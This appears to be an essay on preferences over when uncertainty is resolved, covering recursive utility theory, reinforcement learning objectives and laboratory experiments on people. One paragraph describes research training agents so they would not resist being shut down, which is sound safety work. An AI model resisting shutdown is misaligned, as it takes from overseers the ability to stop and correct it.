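Coherence permits a timing preference but doesn't require one, so an agent would need some other reason to have it. Kreps and Porteus suggested that early news may help with planning that the model leaves out. Epstein and colleagues find this plausible in theory but want a more concrete explanation before they believe it could produce a premium of 25 or 30 percent. Even if Kreps and Porteus are right, the agent wants early news because it helps with planning, and doesn't care about timing alone.

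Feelings are a better reason to care about timing alone. *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory* (Pope and Selten, 2010) describes someone who pays 2 dollars for a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars. The ticket returns 1 dollar on average, so its main benefit may be hope, and a later draw makes the hope last longer. The paper also notes that many people would not want to know the exact day of their death years in advance. Curiosity and fear can each make someone prefer to hear news earlier or to hear it later. These feelings seem to me reasonable grounds for a person's preference, because a month of hope or dread is part of that person's life whether or not they can act on the news.

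Anxiety is the most obvious of these feelings, but recursive utility can't represent its most natural form. Epstein and colleagues point out that anxiety should matter more when someone has to live with it for longer. An anxious person would then demand more compensation for a gamble that resolves in a year than for one that resolves tomorrow, and would mind the same gamble less as its date approached. (Epstein and colleagues write that willingness to bear the risk declines as the date approaches, which is the wrong way round given their premise.)

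Dynamic consistency rules out an anxious person's preference, which depends on the time between now and the news. If the agent would swap a gamble for a sure amount on the day before the gamble resolves, it must be willing to make the same swap at every earlier date. In the example with RRA of 2, a coin that pays 16 or 1 and lands on the payment date is worth a sure 1.88, whether we ask the agent one step before the toss or three. If the coin lands one step before the payment, it is worth a sure 2.56, also regardless of when we ask. The agent's valuation depends on the time between the news and the payoff.

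Suppose an anxious person owns a gamble that resolves at the end of December. In January they sell it for 60 to be rid of the worry, and on the day before the draw they buy it back for 80. They now have the same gamble and 20 less, but they also had almost a year without worry, so they wasted the 20 only if that calm was worth less to them. Growing anxiety might therefore be a good reason to pay for early news, but it can't justify the premiums in these models. Epstein and colleagues conclude that if people think of anxiety when they say what they would pay, their answers overstate the premium that recursive utility can explain.

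### Pope's objection

Robin Pope has argued since the 1980s that expected utility theory neglects what people know at each stage before an outcome. Pope and Selten extend the criticism to Kreps and Porteus.

Pope and Selten start from a *limit property*: as one outcome approaches certainty, the effect of the date of the news should shrink to zero. They then assume that the utility of a gamble resolving at date τ is the average of some function z(x, τ) over its outcomes x. As x approaches certainty, this average approaches z(x, τ), so the limit property requires z(x, τ) to be the same for every τ. The date then can't matter for any gamble. They conclude that the Kreps–Porteus theory can't allow timing preferences without violating the limit property.

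This conclusion doesn't follow, because Kreps–Porteus utility need not be an average of that kind at every date. The squared aggregator is a counterexample. A chance q of receiving 9 is worth 81q if resolved early and 81q² if resolved late. Both values approach 81 as q approaches 1, and zero as q approaches 0. The timing preference therefore disappears near certainty, as Pope and Selten want, but at q = 1/2 early resolution is worth 40.5 and late resolution 20.25.

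Their medical example is harder to answer. A patient has a 45 percent chance of going blind after 50 months, a 45 percent chance of losing all sense of balance, and a 10 percent chance of staying well. After 46 months, they will learn which it will be. A treatment would remove the risk to their balance but raise the chance of blindness to 90 percent. The patient thinks blindness is slightly worse than losing their balance. Independence implies that they should refuse the treatment, since an even mixture of the two risks must be better than the worse one alone.

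Pope and Selten think the patient could reasonably accept it. With the treatment, the patient would know which disability to expect, and so could learn Braille and adjust emotionally. All the uncertainty resolves in the same month, so the example challenges the assumption of independence at a single date, which Kreps and Porteus keep.

Learning Braille is an action, and an expected utility maximiser who must act before the news arrives could make the same choice, so modelling the patient's preparation explains that part of the example. If the patient also hates not knowing which disability is coming, no hidden action explains the choice, and the Kreps–Porteus theory can't describe it. The example shows that the theory leaves out some reasonable attitudes to uncertainty, but not that the attitudes it does describe are irrational.

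### What does it cost to be indifferent?

An agent that doesn't care when uncertainty is resolved won't pay for useless news, but in standard models it must generally give up either dynamic consistency or separate attitudes to time and risk. Kubler and colleagues study such an agent that keeps the separate attitudes.

They use *dynamic ordinal certainty equivalent* (DOCE) preferences, which Selden and Stux introduced in 1978:

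U = u(c₀) + βu(ĉ₁) + β²u(ĉ₂) + …

Here ĉₜ is the certainty equivalent of consumption at date t, calculated from the agent's probabilities today. One function determines the certainty equivalents and another, u, determines how the agent trades off consumption between dates, so attitude to risk is separate from willingness to shift consumption over time. The formula uses only today's probabilities for each date taken separately, so it doesn't matter when the news arrives or whether high consumption at one date tends to come with high consumption at others.

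These preferences can be inconsistent over time. For example, suppose an agent has relative risk aversion of 2, an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of 1 and no discounting. It ranks plans for two future dates by multiplying the certainty equivalents of consumption at each date. A fair coin lands at the first date. After heads, the agent consumes 4 and then 1. After tails, it can choose either 2 and then 2, or 1 and then 5.

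Before the toss, a plan for 2 and 2 has certainty equivalents of 2.67 and 1.33, with a product of 3.56. A plan for 1 and 5 has certainty equivalents of 1.60 and 1.67, with a product of 2.67, so the agent plans for 2 and 2. After tails, the product is 4 for 2 and 2 and 5 for 1 and 5, so the agent switches to 1 and 5. An Epstein–Zin agent with the same RRA and EIS would choose 1 and 5 both before and after the toss.

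Kubler and colleagues found two conditions that together remove this conflict for an agent choosing how much to save and which assets to hold. First, the agent's attitudes to time and to risk must both take the standard power form, so that its choices scale with its wealth. Second, the certainty equivalent of the return on its best portfolio must be the same in every situation it could reach at a given date. The second condition holds, for example, if the odds for asset returns next year don't depend on what happens this year, though the returns can still differ from year to year.

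Suppose the agent has 200 after good news and 100 after bad news, and each unit it saves is worth a sure 1.05 next year in both cases. It saves the same share of its wealth either way, so at every later date it consumes half as much after bad news as after good news. The news changes the scale of the plan but gives the agent no reason to revise it. For DOCE agents with power-form preferences, Kubler and colleagues prove that this return condition is necessary and sufficient for dynamic consistency.

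When the condition holds, an Epstein–Zin agent and a DOCE agent with the same attitudes to time and risk save the same amounts and buy the same assets. They would disagree about a tree with early news, where two branches have the same consumption now and different, already known, consumption later. But such a tree can't arise from these choices. If an agent's wealth is the same in both branches, so is its later consumption, and if its wealth differs, its consumption already differs now. Nobody could therefore tell from the agents' portfolios that the Epstein–Zin agent may be willing to pay a large premium for early news while the DOCE agent would pay nothing.

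When returns don't meet the condition, the DOCE agent will want to change its plans. Kubler and colleagues measure the resulting loss by comparing a resolute agent, which sticks to its first plan, with a sophisticated one, which plans around its later choices. They score both by the agent's initial preferences and express the difference as a share of consumption. With an EIS of 1 and three periods, they prove that a very small departure from the condition causes no loss to a first approximation.

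They also simulated larger departures. With 30 periods, an RRA of 5 and an EIS of 0.5, the loss was below 0.5 percent in one case where the safe interest rate switched at random between −10 and 10 percent. It could reach about 8 percent when the rate switched between −30 and 30 percent. The loss grew with the planning horizon at first but changed little between 60 and 90 periods.

For a more realistic test, they simulated asset returns that match the historical averages and volatility of American stocks and safe assets, with a 60-year horizon and RRA of 10. The loss was about 1 percent or less for an EIS up to 0.75. For an EIS of 1.5, as in the long-run risk model, they report a loss of about 4 percent in the introduction but about 7 percent in the section on the simulations. They cite a 2022 study of consumers' expectations that estimates the EIS at between 0.5 and 0.8, which would make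 the smaller losses more relevant to real households.

Kubler and colleagues warn that we can't compare these losses directly with the timing premia of Epstein and colleagues, because the two papers model different risks. The figures also measure different things, since the DOCE agent's loss is a loss by its own initial standards, while an agent that pays a timing premium gets something it wants. Someone who thinks useless news is worth nothing can still reasonably prefer the DOCE agent, which in the more realistic cases loses only about 1 percent of consumption through its inconsistency.

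## Can a timing preference be built into a reinforcement learning agent?

To give a reinforcement learning agent a preference over when uncertainty is resolved, a designer can replace expected return with a recursion such as Vₜ = W(rₜ, E[Vₜ₊₁]), where W is curved and rewards take the place of consumption. This requires only a small change to a standard learning rule, but the changed rule may not converge, and a good score on the objective doesn't show that the agent has the preference.

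### Why the axioms for reward rule it out

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. Kreps–Porteus preferences are a counterexample, so any set of axioms that implies the hypothesis must rule them out.

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, starts from preferences over prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. None of its uncertainty has resolved yet, which is why Pitis compares prospects to the temporal lotteries of Kreps and Porteus. Seven axioms, which include independence and dynamic consistency, lead to

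U(s, a, π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, π)].

Here U(s, a, π) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following policy π, and s′ is the next state.

The proof compares how the agent ranks policies just before action a and just after it. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings agree, but a Kreps–Porteus agent also meets that condition. By itself, the condition only makes the value before the action an increasing function of the expected value after it. To show that this function is a straight line, the proof applies the expected utility axioms to mixtures of policies on both sides of the action. This step seems to require reduction across dates, the principle that Kreps and Porteus drop, under which tossing a coin to pick the policy before the action is the same gamble as tossing it afterwards.

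*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) builds reduction into its definitions. The agent has preferences over probability distributions of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. For a distribution A and a single transition t, t·A is the distribution formed by adding t to the front of every history in A. If a coin chooses between distributions A and B, the final distribution is the same whether the coin lands before or after t.

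To the usual axioms of expected utility, Bowling and colleagues add one called temporal γ-indifference. When γ is 1, it concerns an even chance of two histories, one of which will have t added to the front. The agent must not care which one. In general, for every A and B, the agent must be indifferent between these two mixtures:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

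Now let A be a single history h and let B be the empty history, with utility 0. Writing r(t) for the utility of t alone and multiplying through by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Both results have the form a(z) + b(z)v, which is exactly the family of aggregators that are indifferent to timing.

The axioms allow more than a fixed discount factor. In an example from Pitis, an agent walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff and can jump down a level but can't climb back. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. Jumping from the middle path to the low one is worth 80 now, or 70 after one more step on the middle path. With a fixed discount factor of 0.9, the reward for each step on the middle path must then be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever would be worth −20. Similar reasoning gives −30 for the high path, which ranks it below the middle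 path when it should rank above. A discount factor that depends on the state and action can give the right order, but value is still linear in expected future value, so the agent still doesn't care when uncertainty is resolved.

A designer could try to reward early news directly, since histories include what the agent observes, but no fixed bonus would be the right size for every gamble. For the agent with the squared aggregator, early news about a chance q of receiving 9 adds 81q − 81q², which is 20.25 for an even chance and 7.29 for a 90 percent chance.

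In any one environment, a designer can get around this. Pitis shows that for any agent that satisfies the seven axioms and has an optimal policy, some ordinary reward function with a fixed discount factor γ makes that policy optimal. The construction also works for a Kreps–Porteus agent whose values are bounded. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's value for action a in state s, and V(s′) its value for the next state, both assuming optimal choices later. If the designer sets the reward to Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], ordinary reinforcement learning recovers the same values and policy. But the designer has to solve the original problem first and calculate a new reward function whenever the odds change.

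### One evaluation or one at every step

Many reinforcement learning researchers already use objectives that penalise risk. A *static* risk objective applies a risk measure once, to the return from the whole episode. The "early" and "late" buttons produce the same distribution of returns, so every static objective scores them equally, however much it penalises risk.

Static objectives can require memory, though. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, then the agent chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. The objective is the mean return minus λ times its variance. If λ is above 2, the agent's best choice is whichever reward it didn't get the first time, so that the total is always 1. It therefore has to remember its first reward and stick to its plan. If it applied the objective afresh at the second step, there would be no variance left to penalise,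 and it would choose 1 in both cases.

A *nested* risk objective applies the measure again at every step, to the value of what follows. A common choice is entropic risk, which replaces a gamble X with the certainty equivalent

ρ(X) = −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)],

where θ measures risk aversion. The nested objective is then Vₜ = rₜ + γρ(Vₜ₊₁).

The numerical examples from here on are new calculations, not published results. Suppose θ = 1, γ = 0.9, there is no reward now, and a fair coin determines whether the next step's value is 0 or 4. If the coin lands at the next step, the agent finds the certainty equivalent of 0 or 4, which is 0.675, and then discounts it to 0.607. If the coin lands now, the agent discounts the outcomes to 0 or 3.6 before finding the certainty equivalent, which is 0.666. As in the three-date example, the agent prefers the early coin because discounting shrinks the gamble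 before the agent finds its certainty equivalent.

The gap grows with the delay. A coin flip that determines a value ten steps away is worth 0.472 if the coin lands now and 0.235 if it lands when the value arrives. With γ = 1, the timing makes no difference, and the nested objective gives the same result as the static one.

Other nested objectives behave differently. Suppose an agent values a gamble by the mean of its worst half, and will receive the sum of two fair coins that each pay 0 or 1. The sum is 0 a quarter of the time, 1 half of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The worst half is split equally between 0 and 1, so evaluating the sum once gives 0.5. If the agent instead sees one coin at a time and applies the same rule at each step, it values each coin at 0, and therefore the sum at 0.

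This agent doesn't care when a single coin lands, because the worst half of a discounted gamble is just the worst half of the original gamble, discounted. Like Segal's agent, it cares only about whether news arrives in parts, but it doesn't always dislike that. Suppose the first coin gives 0 after tails, and after heads leads to a 90 percent chance of 10 and a 10 percent chance of −10. If the agent evaluates the whole gamble at once, the worst half contains all of the −10s, and the gamble is worth −1. If it evaluates step by step, the gamble after heads is worth 6, so the worst half of the first coin is tails, and the whole gamble is worth 0. The agent would therefore rather learn the result in two steps.

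| Objective | One coin, early or late | All the news at the first step, or in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Any static risk measure | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Nested entropic risk, γ below 1 | Prefers early | Prefers all at the first step |
| Nested mean of the worst half | Indifferent | Depends on the gamble |

A designer who wants a consistent preference for early news should therefore choose the entropic version over the worst-half version. The entropic version also fits a recent theory of how to divide time between projects. *Schedules and Prioritization* (Chen and Urgun, 2026) gives axioms for valuing a project that unfolds in stages. The axioms allow many ways of combining the possible continuations, including the entropic formula, and require a linear combination only if independence is added. With one further axiom, every project has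 a priority index, and the agent does best to work on the one with the highest index.

### A learning rule

Let M(s, a) be the expected value of the next state after action a in state s. The recursion then has two parts:

V(s) = max over a of W(r(s, a), M(s, a))

M(s, a) = E[V(s′)]

An agent can learn M by trial and error. When it takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it calculates the target

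max over a′ of W(r(s′, a′), M(s′, a′))

and moves M(s, a) a small fraction of the way towards it. To act, it picks the action with the highest W(r(s, a), M(s, a)), apart from occasional exploration. If W(r, m) = r + γm, this is the standard Q-learning algorithm with its values written in a different form. The rule assumes that the reward is a known function of the state and action, but a designer can make a random reward part of the next state.

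The rule works with one sample at a time because M is an ordinary average. For any given set of estimates, the only random part of the target is s′, so the targets average to the quantity the recursion specifies.

Peng and Guo (2026) explain in *Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility* why estimating a certainty equivalent directly from samples produces bias. A certainty equivalent has the form f⁻¹(E[f(V)]). An algorithm can estimate E[f(V)] without bias by averaging f(V) over a few samples, but applying f⁻¹ to that average introduces bias because f⁻¹ is curved. The bias is roughly half the second derivative of f⁻¹ times the variance of the sample average.

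The bias can be large in the entropic example. The true certainty equivalent of an even chance of 0 or 4 is 0.675. With ten samples, the estimate averages 0.73, and with two samples it averages 1.34. With one sample, f⁻¹ undoes f, so the estimate is the sampled value and averages 2. An algorithm that used one sample per update would learn to maximise ordinary expected return, and would lose both the risk aversion and the preference for early news.

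To use the learning rule with entropic risk, the agent stores its values on the scale −exp(−V). The aggregator becomes W(r, x) = −exp(−r)(−x)^0.9, which is convex in x and so meets the condition for preferring early resolution. Suppose the agent presses "early" or "late" at step 0, and a coin determines whether it receives 4 or 0 at step 2. After "early", it reaches a state worth either 3.6 or 0. On the new scale, its targets are −0.027 and −1, which average −0.514. After "late", it always reaches a waiting state worth 0.607, so its target is −0.545. The agent learns to press "early" because −0.514 is higher.

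The rule converges if W is increasing and its slope in the second argument never exceeds some number κ below 1. Under these conditions, two sets of estimates that differ by at most d have expected targets that differ by at most κd, because taking a maximum or an average can't make the differences larger. An operation that shrinks differences in this way is called a contraction, and the usual convergence proof for Q-learning applies to it as long as rewards are bounded, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the size of the updates falls at a suitable rate.

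The slope condition also limits how strong the timing preference can be. If a fair coin flip determines which of two futures occurs, and their values differ by D, the versions with early and late resolution can differ in value by at most κD/4.

### When does the recursion have a solution?

If the slope can exceed 1, the recursion may have several solutions or none. Suppose an agent with the squared aggregator, W(r, v) = r + v², receives the same reward at every step. If the reward is 0.2, the equation V = 0.2 + V² has two solutions, 0.276 and 0.724. Repeated updates from 0 converge to 0.276, but updates from above 0.724 grow without limit. If the reward is 0.3, the equation has no solution, and the updates grow without limit from any starting point.

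Epstein–Zin utility has the same weakness. Its slope is β(m/U)^(ρ − α), where m is the certainty equivalent of the future and U is the current value. With relative risk aversion (RRA) of 10, an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of 1.5 and β = 0.9, the exponent is 9.33. The slope then exceeds 1 when m is at least 1.2 percent above U, which can easily happen when an agent's prospects are better than its current payoff. In *Dynamic Programming with Recursive Preferences*, Ren and Stachurski (2020) report that the contraction condition fails for most recursive preferences that economists routinely use.

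They replace it with the condition that today's value must be convex in the values assigned to tomorrow's states. For a Kreps–Porteus aggregator, this is the same convexity test as before, so an agent that always prefers early news meets it. The theorem also requires a lower bound that the recursion never takes values below, and an upper bound that the recursion always maps to something strictly lower.

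A graph of today's value against tomorrow's shows why this is enough. A solution is a point where the curve meets the diagonal, and a convex curve that starts on or above the diagonal and ends below it can meet it only once. In the example with a reward of 0.2, we can take 0 and 0.5 as the bounds, because the recursion maps 0 to 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.45. The only solution between them is 0.276.

Under these conditions, Ren and Stachurski prove that the decision problem has exactly one continuous value function between the bounds and at least one optimal policy. Repeatedly applying the recursion converges to that value function at a geometric rate. The theorem covers exact calculation with known probabilities, so it doesn't prove that an agent learning from samples will converge.

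*Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (Montrucchio and Stanca, 2026) gives the most recent results, for a given consumption stream that may have no upper limit. Whether a solution exists depends on the certainty equivalent of next period's consumption divided by current consumption. With an EIS above 1, a solution exists if this ratio stays safely below β^(−1/ρ), which is about 1.37 for β = 0.9 and an EIS of 1.5. If the ratio is always at or above this limit, there is no solution. With an EIS below 1, consumption must not shrink too fast. For an EIS of 0.5 and the same β, the ratio must stay safely above 0.9.

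Ordinary economic models can be close to these limits. Montrucchio and Stanca found that, for some settings of a classic model of American consumption growth, raising growth by about 5 percent, or in another case lowering it by about 3 percent, removed the solution.

They also show that a solution can be unique in one class and have many rivals outside it. Suppose consumption is 1 forever, with no risk at all. The obvious value is 1, but

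Uₜ = (1 + Aβ^(−t))^(1/ρ)

also solves the Epstein–Zin recursion for every positive A. These extra solutions grow without limit over time if the EIS is above 1 and shrink towards zero if it is below 1. A learning agent that stores one value per state can't represent them, because it is in the same state at every date.

When the EIS is exactly 1, the equation for V can have several solutions, even if value relative to consumption depends only on the current state. Montrucchio and Stanca find two for the constant-volatility model of long-run risk. The calculation of the 27 percent timing premium used the one in which the log of value relative to consumption is linear in the predictable part of growth. An equation for V therefore doesn't always fully specify a preference, and a designer may also have to say which solution the agent should use.

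### Algorithms from 2026

Peng and Guo train neural networks on recursive utility using a method called Certainty Equivalent Learning. One network estimates the certainty equivalent for each state and action. Training adjusts this network until f of its output matches the average of f(V) over sampled next states, so the averaging happens before the curved function f⁻¹ is applied, as in the learning rule above. A second network learns a policy that maximises the aggregator, and a third learns the resulting values. The algorithm needs a simulator of the environment but no formula for how the next state depends on the action.

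They tested the method on two kinds of control problem: a macroeconomic model with Epstein–Zin utility and a choice among several assets. They measured how far the trained networks were from satisfying the recursion and the conditions for an optimal choice in newly simulated states. For most problems the errors were between 0.0001 and 0.001. They also compared some results with exact formulas or standard numerical solutions. This is good evidence that networks can solve these recursions accurately, although they note that neural network training doesn't guarantee the best possible solution.

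*Deep Learning for Dynamic Programming with Recursive Utility Using First-order Conditions* (2026) describes a related method that trains on the conditions an optimal choice must satisfy. In one of its test problems, a household with Epstein–Zin utility decides how much to save, given four sources of random change and a borrowing limit.

*Portfolio Optimization under Recursive Utility via Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2026) reports a more conventional reinforcement learning experiment. Chang used PPO, a standard algorithm, to train trading agents on daily prices of 110 South Korean exchange-traded funds. The agents' objective was either ordinary discounted returns or Epstein–Zin utility. The results below are averages over ten splits of the data into a training period and a later test period.

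| Measure | Discounted returns | Epstein–Zin utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) | 1.22 | 2.07 |
| Largest fall from a peak | 12.26% | 10.38% |
| Cumulative return | −6.47% | 8.23% |

These gains are weak evidence for the objective. Chang ran one trial per split, the Sharpe ratios varied by about 1 between splits, and the test periods probably overlap. Holding equal amounts of every fund gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.3 to 2.7, higher than either agent's.

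Chang's estimate of the certainty equivalent has the bias that Peng and Guo describe, because it averages a fixed number of samples inside the curved function. This bias might partly explain why the results were sensitive to the number of samples. Chang states, citing earlier work for the proof, that the recursion is a contraction with factor β when values are on the scale V^(1 − RRA). This can't hold in general, because the slope on that scale is β(m/U)^(ρ − α), which can exceed 1. The trading agent also has nothing to consume, so Chang uses an accounting variable in place of consumption. Raising this variable doesn't reduce the agent's wealth, so the agent faces no trade-off between consuming now and saving for later.

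### From the objective to the agent's preference

An agent can do well on a recursive objective without having learned to prefer early news. Chang's agent sees new prices every day whatever it does, so it never chooses when uncertainty resolves. Training changes how it trades but may not affect which button it would press in the coin example. Kubler and colleagues showed that, under some conditions, agents with and without a timing preference choose identical portfolios.

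Whether the timing preference carries over to new gambles also depends on how the agent makes decisions. An agent that stores M and calculates W each time it acts will apply the preference to a new gamble if its estimates for that gamble are accurate. A policy network such as Chang's goes straight from the state to an action without calculating W, so any timing preference it shows depends on how it generalises from the choices in its training.

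To give a policy network the preference, a designer would need to train it on choices between early and late news, with different odds, stakes and delays. Varying the odds is especially important because an agent that has merely learned to press "early" would value early news equally at any odds, while an agent with the squared aggregator would value it almost three times as much at a 50 percent chance as at a 90 percent chance. The designer would then have to test the agent on gambles it hadn't seen in training.

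Researchers have trained agents towards a formally stated preference before, though not one about when uncertainty is resolved. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher from the debate about independence, worked with colleagues on agents that wouldn't resist being shut down. They wanted an agent to pursue its goal effectively in an episode of any given length, but to choose randomly between shorter and longer episodes. Their reward function gave the agent less reward each time it repeated an episode length. Simple agents trained this way in small grid worlds learned both behaviours. The team defined a separate measure for each behaviour, so they could check the agents' choices directly instead of relying on the training reward.

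## What have experiments on people and animals found?

In laboratory experiments, many people give something up to hear useless news earlier or in a different form, and monkeys and pigeons also choose such news. The amounts people pay are usually small compared with the premia in asset-pricing models, and Epstein–Zin utility predicts poorly who will pay.

### Paying for early news with video time

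Early news about money helps people plan their spending, so wanting it need not be an intrinsic preference. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017), in *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption Uncertainty*, avoided this problem by using time as the reward. Their subjects either watched YouTube in the lab, which counted as consumption, or did a dull task, moving sliders on a screen. They could not use other websites, because they might have run errands there, and early news would have helped them plan those errands.

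Subjects made all their choices in a first session, then came back one week later and again four weeks after that. Each of these later sessions lasted 90 minutes, divided into 180 half-minute units of video or work. In the main set of choices, a coin toss decided whether a subject got 170 or 10 units of video in the last session. Under option A, the subject tossed the coin at the end of the first session and got 100 units of video in the middle session. Under option B, the subject tossed it five weeks later, at the start of the last session, and the video in the middle session varied from 30 to 170 units across 14 choices.

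Suppose a subject still chooses A when B offers 105 units in the middle session, but switches to B at 110. The subject then values the early toss at about 7.5 units. Option A gives 190 units on average, so the subject's timing premium is 3.9 percent. This method measures the premium without assuming a particular utility function.

The 61 subjects, mostly students in Berlin, had an average premium of 4.52 percent, or about four minutes of video, and a median of zero. The premium was below 2 percent for 59 percent of subjects and above 10 percent for 15 percent, including two people who would give up more than a third of their video. Nobody had a strong preference for the late toss. Meissner and Pfeiffer treat these figures as upper bounds, since knowing how long they would be working may still have been useful to some subjects.

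The published version, *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (2022), gives an average premium of around 5 percent. Kubler and colleagues report that roughly 40 percent of its subjects were indifferent to timing.

We can't compare 5 percent directly with a premium of 27 percent for resolving a lifetime of risk, because this coin toss affects only one afternoon. But the toss is risky enough that the theory still predicts a large premium. By my calculation, an Epstein–Zin agent with relative risk aversion (RRA) of 2, an elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS) of 2 and no discounting would give up 21 percent of its video for the early toss.

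### Does Epstein–Zin utility predict who pays?

Three more sets of choices measured how much each subject disliked risk, how willing they were to shift video between sessions, and how much they discounted the later session. In Epstein–Zin utility, these three attitudes determine the timing premium, so Meissner and Pfeiffer could predict each subject's premium and compare it with the measured one.

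For the 2017 subjects as a group, the estimates of α and ρ were both 0.708. The theory predicts indifference to timing when the two are equal, which fits the median subject but not the minority with large premia. Individuals' predicted premia were not significantly related to their measured premia. The 2022 version found a negative correlation, so people with higher predicted premia tended to pay less.

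Fourteen choices give only a rough estimate of each attitude. This measurement error would push a true positive correlation towards zero, but it wouldn't normally make it negative. In the 2017 data, the three attitudes also failed to explain the measured premia when Meissner and Pfeiffer entered them separately in a regression, without the Epstein–Zin formula. Another formula based on the same attitudes might therefore do no better.

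An earlier experiment gave the theory more support. In *Do Individuals Have Preferences Used in Macro-Finance Models?*, Brown and Kim (2013) found that most subjects preferred early resolution and that most had relative risk aversion above the inverse of their elasticity of intertemporal substitution, as Epstein–Zin utility requires of people who prefer early resolution. Meissner and Pfeiffer object that earlier experiments inferred premia from the model instead of measuring them directly. They also argue that experiments with money can't distinguish wanting early resolution for its own sake from wanting it in order to plan. I find their test more convincing, though it is one experiment with one kind of reward.

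### Good news in parts, bad news at once

The coin in the YouTube experiment reveals the whole outcome at once. In *The Thrill of Gradual Learning*, Gul, Natenzon and colleagues (2024) tested news that arrives in parts. Each of 125 students picked one of three boxes on a screen and won 10 dollars if it held a prize. They then chose how to find out whether they had won.

When one of the three boxes held a prize, a student could choose to have their own box opened first and learn the result immediately, or to have the other two opened first, a minute apart. In the gradual version, the first box opened could rule out a win but not guarantee one. The student's chance fell from one third to zero if that box held the prize, and rose to one half if it was empty.

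With two prizes, the gradual version did the opposite. An empty first box meant the student had won, while a prize in the first box lowered their chance of winning from two thirds to one half. In two further problems, all the boxes opened together, either at the start or after two minutes.

| Problem | Share choosing the earlier option |
|---|---|
| One prize, boxes opened one by one | 39% |
| Two prizes, boxes opened one by one | 59% |
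| One prize, all boxes opened together | 66% |
| Two prizes, all boxes opened together | 65% |

The percentages exclude students who would switch for one cent, who made up 16 to 25 percent in each problem. About a third of students refused to switch even for 50 cents.

A Kreps–Porteus agent can't prefer the gradual version with one prize and the immediate version with two. With one prize, the student's chances of winning after the first box opens, in three equally likely cases, are 1, 0 and 0 with immediate news and ½, ½ and 0 with gradual news. With two prizes, they are 1, 1 and 0 with immediate news and 1, ½ and ½ with gradual news. In both problems, gradual news replaces a 1 and a 0 with two halves, so an agent that uses a single curve to value the chance of winning must rank the two versions the same way both times.

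Other theories also fail to explain this result. The agents in Dillenberger's theorem on one-shot resolution never strictly prefer the gradual version. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica proposed that people enjoy suspense and surprise, but the two problems are mirror images in their model, so it also predicts the same choice in both.

Gul and colleagues explain the results with *peak-trough utility*, which Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Random Evolving Lotteries and Intrinsic Preference for Information*, derive from axioms. The agent gets some utility from its chance of winning at each moment, and extra utility, positive or negative, from the highest and lowest chances along the way. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the chances at the three moments, the sequence is worth

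(1 − h − l) × average of v(pₜ) + h × v(highest pₜ) + l × v(lowest pₜ).

With one prize, a student who loses in the gradual version may at least have reached a chance of one half, which someone who puts a positive weight h on the peak will like. With two prizes, a student who wins in the gradual version may first have dropped to a chance of one half, which someone who puts a positive weight l on the low point will dislike. For example, v(p) = p^1.1 with h and l both at 0.2 reproduces the majority choice in all four problems.

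Individual students' choices varied widely. Only 12 percent of students made the majority choice in every problem. Another 19 percent always chose the earlier option, 11 percent always chose the later one, and 16 percent were indifferent throughout. Peak-trough utility can describe most of these types if the weights differ between people, but no single set of weights describes a typical student.

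### How much does the description matter?

Uncertainty about the size of a prize and uncertainty about the chance of winning it can be resolved in the same way. Lee, Ngangoue and Schotter (2024), in *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains*, showed 200 people three cards, one of which would determine their payoff. They could have two cards removed at once, or have one removed and then wait 15 seconds for the next. In one version, the cards showed amounts of money, such as 40, 60 and 80 credits. In the other, they showed a 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of winning 100 credits.

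Removing one of the money cards leaves an average of 50, 60 or 70, while removing two leaves 40, 60 or 80, which is a wider spread. By the convexity test, a Kreps–Porteus agent therefore removes two cards at once if its curve is convex everywhere, and one by one if it is concave everywhere. The same argument applies to the probability cards, so the agent should choose the same method for both.

People chose differently for money than for probabilities. For money, they chose gradual removal 76 percent of the time. For probabilities, they chose it 44 percent of the time and chose to remove both cards at once 49 percent of the time. Of the 200 subjects, 43 percent mostly chose gradual removal for money and mostly chose to remove both cards at once for probabilities. When Lee and colleagues asked another 51 people how much they would need to be paid to switch, the average was about 64 cents for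 money cards and 40 cents for probability cards.

Interest in gradual news fell in two further tests. When Lee and colleagues described the outcomes as losses, more people chose to remove both cards at once, but the gap between money and probabilities remained. In a version with four cards, people who saw the best card removed first became less interested in removing the rest one by one.

Lee and colleagues suggest that people compare the gamble they face now with the gambles they might face after one card is removed. Someone with money cards for 40, 60 and 80 may hope to reach a gamble between 60 and 80. In a follow-up experiment, people saw larger differences between amounts of money than between probabilities, and those who valued the possible later gambles more were more likely to choose gradual removal. This explanation doesn't depend on the length of the wait, which seems sensible to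 me because 15 seconds is hardly long enough for anxiety to build up. We may learn little from these choices about waiting weeks for a medical result.

People's preferences over timing also depend on how the same uncertainty is described. Nielsen (2020), in *Preferences for the resolution of uncertainty and the timing of information*, presented uncertainty either as a compound lottery or as information about an outcome. Subjects preferred the lottery to resolve later but wanted the information earlier, and they were willing to pay for the timing they preferred in both cases. They showed no aversion to gradual news in either case.

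*Timing and skewness of information revelation*, by Diecidue, Langer and colleagues, reports an experiment that rules out a natural explanation for the difference in timing preferences, that people feel differently about a coin that has already landed than about one still to be tossed. The paper also reports that preferences over skewed news differ between the two descriptions.

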